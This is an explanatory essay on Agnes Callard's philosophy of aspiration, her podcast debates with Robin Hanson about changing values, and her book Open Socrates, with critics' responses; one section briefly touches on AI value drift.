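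Callard replied with a theorem from geometry. A square whose side is the diagonal of another square has twice that square's area. A student who works this out now knows a theorem she didn't know before, so it would be odd for her to say she has learned that she was always the sort of person who would think so. Callard thinks that people learn values in the same way. They attend to some things, discard others and end up with a grasp they did not have before.

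Her example is a problem for Hanson's framework, as he partly admitted. The theorem is true in every possible state, so learning it rules none of them out. In the simplest version of the theory, Hanson said, a person who hasn't yet worked it out is just defective. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it shows that at least one familiar kind of learning does not fit his description. Learning to love a city may still be a different kind. Anyone who follows a geometric proof reaches the same answer, whereas a person who likes mushrooms is no more correct than one who can't stand them. Callard conceded that sensory pleasures are a special case and put mushrooms at the far end of a spectrum, where all a person has to do is try.

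Hanson's account better explains the mushrooms and most of what happens in Paris, but it fits slower changes too easily. If a hypnotist made Hanson love Paris, he could still say he had learned that he was the sort of person who loves Paris after hypnosis. His account therefore cannot distinguish learning from manipulation, and Callard's theory is about that difference.

He also asked whether any of this matters, since people would do much the same things either way. Callard did not press him. She said she could even accept a version of Plato's theory that learning is recollection, in which people discover values that were in them from the start, as long as it allowed everyone to share the same ones. She conceded more than she needed to, because the two views can lead to different decisions. Gina, the music student in Callard's book, might find her first five concerts boring. If her tastes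 are fixed, her boredom is evidence that she is not a music lover, and she should consider giving up. But if she is still learning to hear what is there, she should expect to be bored at this stage.

Hanson could add a state in which the pleasure arrives at the twentieth concert. His framework would then help Gina decide when to stop, which Callard's does not. Callard had said earlier in the episode that aspiration can become pathological, with people as well as with subjects, when someone puts a lot of effort into seeing a value and gets nowhere, but she did not say how that person could tell that it had.

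### Two aspirations

To make the dispute more concrete, the hosts described their own aspirations. Callard warned that she would be inarticulate about hers, as people who are still aspiring usually are. She wants people to be able to talk through whatever is going on in their lives without shrinking from any of it. She thinks most people now stop such conversations early because they don't feel up to them. She compared this to the time when only a small elite could read, and proposed "universal conceptual literacy", a general grasp of the basic ideas of logic, ethics, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge.

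Hanson doubted that people can see themselves well enough for this. In his book *The Elephant in the Brain*, he argues that conscious thought is a small part of what the brain does, and that it evolved largely so that people could defend their actions when accused of breaking a rule. He suggested that a person's values might be like the interior of Jupiter, obscure because they are hard to reach, no matter what concepts the person has. Callard conceded that this might make her project impossible.

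Hanson offered an easier plan. A community of intellectuals could study people's motives in general and report the averages honestly, for anyone else to consult. Someone who could not bear to look at their own height, he suggested, would still benefit from hearing that most people are between four and seven feet tall. Callard answered that this was like wanting to appreciate modern art, finding it hard, and deciding to sit outside the museum and count the visitors instead. She wants people to wake up, and she thought Hanson was offering to put more facts into their dreams. Hanson replied that some people know they are dreaming and can decide to wake, so facts supplied in a dream may be a step towards waking.

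Callard accepted that there have to be steps, and said that the most important first one is to treat other people inquisitively. But she thought Hanson had turned her goal into a means to something he already valued, knowledge, and then found an easier means. Someone who wants to love music in order to impress people can find an easier way to impress them, but nothing else will satisfy someone who wants to love music for its own sake. The comparison explains well why the averages would not satisfy her, but it gives Hanson no reason to want what she wants. She acknowledged this, saying that if he did not share the value, he would find it hard even to see what she was talking about.

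Hanson's own answer was modest. He has chosen to be an intellectual who looks for big neglected problems, and he would give up lesser traits that get in the way. If he were less proud, for example, others might cooperate with him more and build on his work. This is self-cultivation rather than aspiration by Callard's definitions, though she did not say so. She warned him that a flaw often looks tiny to someone who hasn't started working on it. Philosophy had looked tiny to her in the same way when she thought it meant being better at debate.

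### Adding and subtracting values

Hanson and Callard returned to the question in February 2026 in *Can We Change Values?*, which began with Hanson's claim that people's heads are full of things they picked up quickly and carelessly from parents, films and so on. He concluded that people should be ready to doubt all of it, including their values. In 2021 he had tried to explain apparent changes in values as discoveries about fixed ones, but now he asked how people should go about changing them.

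This time Callard was the one who saw an obstacle to doubting values. She thinks that valuing something involves three dispositions, which are to believe that it is good, to want to pursue it, and to have feelings such as loss or jealousy about it. For instance, she believes that square dancing is valuable but doesn't want to do it, so she doesn't value it in the full sense. To doubt something is to ask whether it is true, and only the first of these dispositions can be true or false. And if she asks whether a value is a good one to have, she must judge it by another value that she isn't questioning. She had made a similar point in *Meta* about philosophers who advise people to "step back" from their desires, saying that the person who has stepped back is still the same person.

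Hanson replied that beliefs are no different, since nobody can question one belief without relying on others. Callard objected that Descartes had tried to doubt everything until he reached something he could not doubt, and that nobody has attempted the same with desires. But even if people cannot doubt all their values at once, they could still doubt some of them, and she agreed that people can test one value against another. She thought any resulting changes would be shallow, because what a person cares about most would stay the same.

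Callard thought that deeper change comes from adding. People improve their beliefs by throwing out false ones, but they improve their values by coming to appreciate more fully something they already care about a little, and other values then fade into the background. Hanson thought that adding and subtracting were two ways of describing the same process of adjusting weights. He listed other ways to change one's values, such as spending time with different people, looking harder at the consequences of a value, and comparing one's choices in similar cases to see whether they are consistent. Callard said that many of these methods change a person's values the way a pill might, without the person directly doing the changing. Hanson did not care about that, as long as the methods worked.

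Their examples from their own lives are more useful than the definitions. Callard collected books as a schoolgirl, but in college she realised that she cared only about the ideas in them, and the objects stopped mattering, which fits her account exactly. Hanson said that he had once wanted the usual marks of academic status and now cares less about them. Callard retold this as another case of adding, in which status receded as he came to care about insight. But one of the two causes he had given was that he had met high-status people and thought they got disappointingly little out of it, which a person could learn without finding anything better to care about.

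Hanson's second example was politics. He had become much less libertarian after studying cultural evolution, which convinced him that many modern values may die out because the cultures that hold them don't sustain themselves. He noticed that the cultures that had lasted were not very libertarian. He had always assumed that his values were compatible with a culture's survival, and when he saw a conflict he had to decide which mattered more to him. A discovery about facts had weakened a value he held strongly, through the kind of consistency test that Callard considered shallow.

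Her claim that people change their values by adding new ones looks too strong, even if it describes the changes she finds most interesting. She was more cautious in 2021, when she said that people can also aspire to lose a value, though her book gave only one example, which she had doubts about. Hanson changed his view more, ending the later episode by saying that standard decision theory assumes people's values don't change, when they clearly do.

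### Value drift and AI

When Callard first explained aspiration to him, Hanson said he mostly heard about changes in values as "value drift", which people try to prevent. The term refers to change in values over time, across generations or from humans to their machine successors. In discussions of AI risk, he said, people fear that their machine descendants will move away from human values. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a separate conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson it would be bad if most of the value in the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson answered that human values have already changed a great deal through history, and that people should expect more change.

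Callard did not respond to the remark about AI, but her theory is relevant to it. If people can learn values, a later generation that cares about different things may have seen something its ancestors missed, and in that case the ancestors would be wrong to prevent the change. The theory offers them little reassurance, though, because they might not be able to tell whether their descendants had learned something or merely gone astray.

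Callard and Hanson discussed AI in two episodes in the spring of 2023, "Alignment and Competition" on 17 May and "AI Risk" on 31 May. David Duvenaud, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, was the guest on the second. He later co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", which argues that people could slowly lose their influence over society even if researchers learn to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He discussed the paper in an interview with Rob Wiblin.

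AI came up again at the end of *Can We Change Values?*. Hanson observed that many people value what is distinctively human and are repelled when they imagine AIs that lack it. Callard said she wasn't repelled, and suggested that those who are might accuse her and Hanson of taking humanity for granted, much as he had once taken for granted that his values were adaptive. Hanson compared these people to conservatives who want to preserve the country they grew up in, and who find that the young never knew it and don't much care.

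Callard thought her account could help the two sides talk. If people could only make their values consistent, someone who cares about humanity would have nothing to say to a person who consistently doesn't. On her account, people can also come to care more about what they already care about a little, which gives the first person something to appeal to. The other side could make a similar appeal, inviting those who are repelled to look for value in minds unlike their own. Her account doesn't settle which side has more to learn.

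## "Open Socrates" and the work since 2025

In *Open Socrates*, published by W. W. Norton on 14 January 2025, Callard tries to turn Socrates' habit of questioning people into a theory of how to live. As a college senior, she stood on the steps of the Art Institute of Chicago, the nearest thing she could find to the Athenian marketplace, and asked strangers whether they would like a philosophical discussion. They were intrigued at first and then wanted to get away from her. She told Nautilus in January 2025 that she has spent her life since then looking for a way to do this without driving people away.

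### Untimely questions

Callard begins with Leo Tolstoy. By his early fifties he was world-famous and had a good marriage, but he could not stop asking why he did anything. Why look after his estate, or care how his children turned out, if everyone was going to die? He found no answers and thought about suicide. Eventually he decided that the questions had no answers and turned to faith. Callard calls this a cop-out, because she thinks they do.

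She calls questions of this kind untimely. The Metropolitan Review's *Your Own Intellectual Jesus* quotes her definition of them as questions that people need answers to before they are ready to ask them. Suppose Anna, who has a six-year-old daughter, wonders what it takes to be a good mother. She can't leave this question open the way she could leave open the year of Napoleon's birth, because she is already raising her daughter according to some answer. Callard calls such an answer "load-bearing".

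Most people avoid untimely questions by living about fifteen minutes at a time. *Examined Lives* (Táíwò, 2025) describes them as doing whatever seems right in one situation and then moving on to the next, where they may follow the opposite principle. Callard doesn't accept that they are too busy to do better. In *What Socrates can teach us*, she told UChicago News that people use urgency as an excuse.

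The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Book Review* that people often examine an answer while still using it. Someone thinking of leaving a job, for example, quietly looks for another while working as before. He is right that people can act on an answer without being certain of it. Callard could still say that a person who has committed years to an answer is likely to judge it badly, but that shows only that the question is hard to ask.

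Tolstoy is also an odd example of someone who stopped asking. Táíwò points out that Tolstoy campaigned against private ownership of land, worked alongside his former serfs, and wanted science to answer questions such as how to farm without oppressing people.

### Savage commands and ethical theories

Callard thinks most people get their answers from what she calls "savage commands". The body drives them towards pleasure and away from pain, and their social group drives them towards pride and away from shame. Both kinds of command are forceful and clear, but they keep changing. A man has a third drink because his body craves it, and the next morning the same body makes him regret it. Callard calls this wavering. People also waver when they support free speech until an opponent speaks, or when they have a proverb ready for each side of any decision. She also counts weakness of will, the subject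 of her dissertation, as wavering. She objects to wavering because people must later admit there was no point in what they did.

RealClearBooks' *A Question Well-Posed* (2025) describes how she uses the same two sources to sort the main theories of ethics. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest pleasure for the greatest number, puts the commands of the body in order. Kant's ethics, which tests a rule of action by asking whether everyone could follow it, does the same for the commands of the group. Aristotle's virtue ethics is an attempt to bring the two into harmony. Kant would have rejected his place in this scheme, since he thought that moral duties come from reason and bind people regardless of what their neighbours approve of. Even if Callard is right about where each theory comes from, its origin is little evidence of whether it is true.

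Callard's own theory starts from the claim that nobody yet knows how to live. She thinks the best life would be based on that knowledge, and that people who lack it should lead the second-best life, which is spent looking for it. She also accepts the Socratic doctrine that virtue is knowledge, so she thinks people become braver and more just by inquiring.

In *What Would Socrates Do?*, a blog review of his co-host's book, Hanson grants that if inquiry is the main good, answers to many other questions follow, but points out that answers would also follow if the main good were pleasure. Callard writes in the book that she is not presenting the Socratic criticisms of other views as valid, and that describing Socratic ethics was a big enough task for one book. This is candid, but she promises a case for the philosophical life in her subtitle, and she postpones a large part of that case by not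 arguing for its central assumption.

Hanson also doubts that most conflicts come from confusion about a good that everyone shares. Two patients who need the same donated kidney may agree about everything and still both want it.

### Two people and two jobs

Callard's account of the Socratic method predates the book. In 2018 she told Cowen that Socrates had found an "adversarial division of epistemic labor", in which two people who both want the truth split the search into two jobs. She takes the jobs from a dispute between William Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, and the American philosopher William James. Clifford held that nobody should believe anything on insufficient evidence, as she explained to Hanson in the podcast episode *William James vs William Clifford*. James answered that people have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods, and that these goals conflict,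 because a person who believes nothing avoids every falsehood but also misses every truth.

In remarks that New Savanna (2020) quotes, Callard agrees with James about the problem but rejects his solution, a leap of faith. She gives each goal to a different person. One proposes answers and the other tries to refute them, much as a manufacturer tries to make an unbreakable product and a tester tries to break it.

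Callard worked on this during her Guggenheim year. In her statement for the Guggenheim Foundation, she wrote that arguing looks like fighting, yet people can discover their unknown gaps in knowledge only when someone proves them wrong. Her essay on Socratic humility appeared in the collection *Radical Humility* in March 2021. *Boston Review* then republished it as "Against Persuasion", according to Modrak's *Radical Humility reprinted in Boston Review*. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Against Persuasion* (2021), Callard says that neither party to a Socratic dispute may settle on an answer until the other gives the same one.

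Suppose Anna says that a good mother protects her child from harm. Her friend Ben asks whether she would let her daughter learn to ride a bicycle, and she says yes. He asks whether the girl will fall off, and Anna sees that her original answer would rule out bicycles. She now says that a good mother protects her child from serious harm. Ben asks what she would do if her daughter grew up and wanted to be a firefighter. Anna would be frightened, but she thinks it would be wrong to stop her. She has no third answer, but she has learned, just from being refuted, that a good mother sometimes lets her child take a serious risk.

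Socrates called himself a gadfly, which stings people, and a midwife, who helps them give birth to ideas. Callard argues that both describe the same activity, and the example makes that plausible. It also matters that Ben is a parent. Kipnis (2025), in *Is Agnes Callard Making You Uncomfortable?*, notes the risk in asking someone whether her marriage will last, since the person asking has much less at stake. In Callard's reading, Socrates avoided this risk by moving to questions that both people need to answer, such as what courage is.

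### Moore's paradox and Meno's paradox

After the conversation, Anna still has to put her daughter to bed, and she will go on protecting her much as before. Callard connects Anna's position with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Honey may never spoil, and Anna may not believe that, but she can't sincerely say, "Honey never spoils, but I don't believe that." For a similar reason, people find it easy to admit that they were wrong and hard to admit that they are wrong now. Callard argues that refutation makes the second admission possible. Anna can't drop her answer until she has a better one, but with Ben's help she can see that her current answer is false.

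Mowshowitz sees no paradox here, and no conflict between James's two goals, because he thinks that beliefs come in degrees. A scoring rule that forecasters use supports his view. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim probability p, and her penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. If she is 80 per cent confident, her expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest, at 0.16, when she reports p = 0.8. If she reports 0.5 to avoid committing herself, it is 0.25. She can follow this one rule without anyone else's help, and it rewards both reaching truths and avoiding errors.

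But she can't use the rule to judge whether 80 per cent was a sensible figure, and Callard has a better argument on this point. She told Nautilus that she tries to think of the objections before every lecture, and that the audience surprises her every time. Her experience is good evidence that other people catch mistakes she would miss. She goes further in the book and says that she cannot judge her own beliefs false, which seems too strong. Hanson suggests that a person working alone can sometimes list every plausible position on a topic and consider each in turn.

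Meno's paradox, from Plato's *Meno*, is about how anyone can search for what they don't know. If they already know it, they have no need to search, and if they don't, they won't recognise it when they find it. Callard answers that two people who disagree can search even though neither knows the truth, because each can test their answer against the other's.

Plato's own illustration is the doubled square that Callard had used against Hanson. A slave has to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2. He tries doubling the side, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, then tries a side of 3, which gives 9. After heavy prompting from Socrates, he settles on the original square's diagonal as the side. Callard observes that a person who reaches this answer can see that it is right, which nobody could do with the year of Napoleon's birth. This answers Meno well, because it shows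 that people can recognise an answer they did not have before. But as Mowshowitz objects, Socrates already knew the answer, so the case is not evidence that two ignorant people can find one together.

### Problems, questions and machines

Callard thinks most of what people call questions are really problems. A problem is an obstacle to something else a person was doing, and the person loses interest in it once it is out of the way. People ask a real question because they want the answer itself. "Where are my keys?" is a problem because the person asking wants to leave the house, and a true answer such as "not on the surface of the sun" doesn't help them do that.

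Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, turned the question of whether machines can think into the problem of building one that can pass for a human in conversation. According to a blog post by Sathe, Callard remarks in the book that language models easily pass this test, but that people still don't quite accept the result as proof of thinking and have mostly asked for a new test.

Callard herself defines thinking as a social search for better answers to questions that people find themselves already answering, carried out by resolving disagreements. A computer would count as thinking if it could play Anna's part or Ben's well enough to help people inquire into one of these "untimely" questions. Current language models can easily produce objections like Ben's, so some probably qualify. A mathematician working out a proof alone, however, is thinking only in an extended sense. Callard knows that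 nobody uses the word this way, but she holds that usage alone cannot refute a definition reached by argument.

### Politics

Callard next applies the method to politics, love and death, where she thinks people do worst. She treats what people ordinarily want from each as an imperfect copy of inquiry.

In an excerpt from the book, which Nautilus published on 30 October 2025 as "The Pretense of Political Debate", Callard argues that a persuader isn't free to speak the truth, although most people would call a conversation free if people change their minds only through persuasion. Her reason is that a persuader succeeds only when the listener agrees with her. The orator Gorgias boasted that he could talk patients into treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. Since he knew no medicine, he could give them only the feeling of knowing, and for that he had to tell them what they were inclined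 to hear. In Callard's view, debate only adds a second persuader and an audience to choose between them. She considers speech free when it is inquisitive, so that each speaker would be as glad to learn as to convince. She had made similar arguments in her column *Persuade or Be Persuaded* and in a lecture that the Harvard Gazette reported in *In era of bitter division, what would Socrates do?* (2023).

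Gorgias is an awkward example for her because he persuaded patients to accept treatment that a real doctor had recommended, so a persuader who lacks knowledge can still help someone who has it.

Her essay on status left unresolved a conflict between wanting equal worth and wanting to stand out. She now claims that people can have both in a conversation where each takes the other seriously on what matters most. She also denies that anyone can fight injustice, because killing a person doesn't refute his idea. Mowshowitz replies that armies have spread beliefs, and wiped them out, for centuries. Force can do that without showing that a belief is false. But people who fight injustice usually want to stop something, such as a massacre, which doesn't require refuting anyone.

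Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, complains that Callard ignores what makes conversation possible, since people need food, rest, time and some standing before they can inquire together. Callard reads the quarrel between Achilles and Agamemnon in the *Iliad* as a dispute about whether each will treat the other as an equal. Táíwò answers that both could take part in the dispute because they were noblemen, and that the women they quarrelled over were prizes. Callard also recalls that her naturalisation papers listed her as male and that her father would not risk sending them back. She contrasts this with today's politicised disputes over pronouns. Táíwò thinks she makes these disputes look merely symbolic, when some people's medical care depends on them.

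Callard offered a partial reply when she told Miller's Book Review that social harmony is worth pursuing for a Socratic because it makes better conversations possible, not as an end in itself. She could defend decent wages and leisure in the same way. But a Socratic politics would then need an account of who should get them, and Táíwò finds almost none in the book.

### Love and death

Callard follows Socrates in claiming that people do not really love other people. On her account, they are dissatisfied with themselves and want to be better. She thinks knowledge would make them better, so the proper activity for lovers is philosophy. She accepts that a fully Socratic romance would give up exclusivity, sex and taking one's partner as he is. As evidence that people want something like this, she told Nautilus that new couples have long, winding conversations that reliably turn philosophical.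 This is weak evidence, because new couples also talk about their childhoods and their bosses, and they seem to want to learn about each other.

When the interviewer said that so much arguing sounded exhausting, Callard replied that she often hears this. She said that people tolerate more of it with practice, and that she can't handle as much as Socrates did either.

Her chapter on death distinguishes the fear of missing out on future goods from the "fear of never arriving", the fear of dying before finishing something and so having done it for nothing. A person who spends her life looking for knowledge of how to live is especially vulnerable to the second fear. Callard told Miller's Book Review that the search will take more than one lifetime, but that others will complete it. In the book she describes a conference on the unfinished work of a philosopher friend who died at thirty-eight.

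This is a real consolation, but a mason who dies before the cathedral is finished has the same one. It also depends on someone eventually reaching an answer, and Hanson observes that 2,400 years of inquiry into values have brought only modest progress.

### Reviews

Kipnis, who reviewed the book for *The New Republic*, enjoyed Callard's company more than Socrates's, who struck her as "kind of a jerk". She also thinks Callard neglects history. Talking philosophy aloud was normal in a mainly oral culture, and print and literacy made thinking private, so solitary thought need not be a philosophical mistake. Kipnis asks why people shouldn't hold their beliefs lightly and put up with some contradictions. Callard would call this wavering, but wavering about whether a film was good does far less damage than wavering about whether to keep a promise.

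Callard acknowledges in the book that people often think Socrates is a jerk when they first encounter him, and that many continue to think so. But she told Nautilus that he considered refuting people the greatest favour you can do them. Her own practice is gentler than that suggests. She told UChicago News she had learned from the Art Institute that it helps if people come to you, as they do for classes and public events.

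*Agnes Callard's Insistent Answers to Life's Deepest Questions*, a review in The Bulwark, argues that she has lost the spirit of Socrates by answering too much. It contrasts Plato's Socrates, who doesn't know the answers and hopes that others might, with Callard's, who has a theory of everything. This criticism is partly unfair, since on her account somebody has to propose answers before anyone can refute them. The review is more convincing about a story Callard tells from her childhood. She and a friend were short of sugar for brownies, a younger girl pointed to the sugar bowl, and the girl beamed when Callard called her a genius. Callard takes this to show how much people want to direct the minds of others. The review objects that praising a helper is not the same as recognising an equal.

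Jennifer Szalai's review for *The New York Times*, which Business Standard (2025) reprinted, was friendlier. She noted that Callard expects thought to get people out of their most intractable dilemmas, but also admits that thinking about life may not yield the knowledge they want.

### Essays and plans since publication

In April 2025 Callard discussed the book at a festival with William Baude, a constitutional lawyer at her university. Chicago Humanities recorded the conversation as *Philosopher Agnes Callard Has Some Questions About Questions* (2025). She told UChicago News that universities ought to be places of "serious leisure", Aristotle's term for time that is neither work nor relaxation. Students have learned to ask how a course will look on their transcript, and she thinks that as universities gained prestige, they let in the outside pressures they should keep out.

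Callard's essays from 2025 include "I Told My Son To Always Be Himself. Was I Wrong?" in *The Wall Street Journal*, "Where the Wild Things Aren't" in *Asterisk* and "The Missing Shade of White" in *Liberties*. According to her curriculum vitae, she has also written a chapter for a book on the philosophy of Taylor Swift.

Her next book, *Unruliness*, is under contract with Penguin, and the draft is due in May 2027. The subject has interested her since at least September 2018, when the Brazilian magazine *Época* ran a translated piece on it. In the headline, a philosophy professor defines "indisciplina", probably a translation of "unruliness", as emigrating with no fixed destination.
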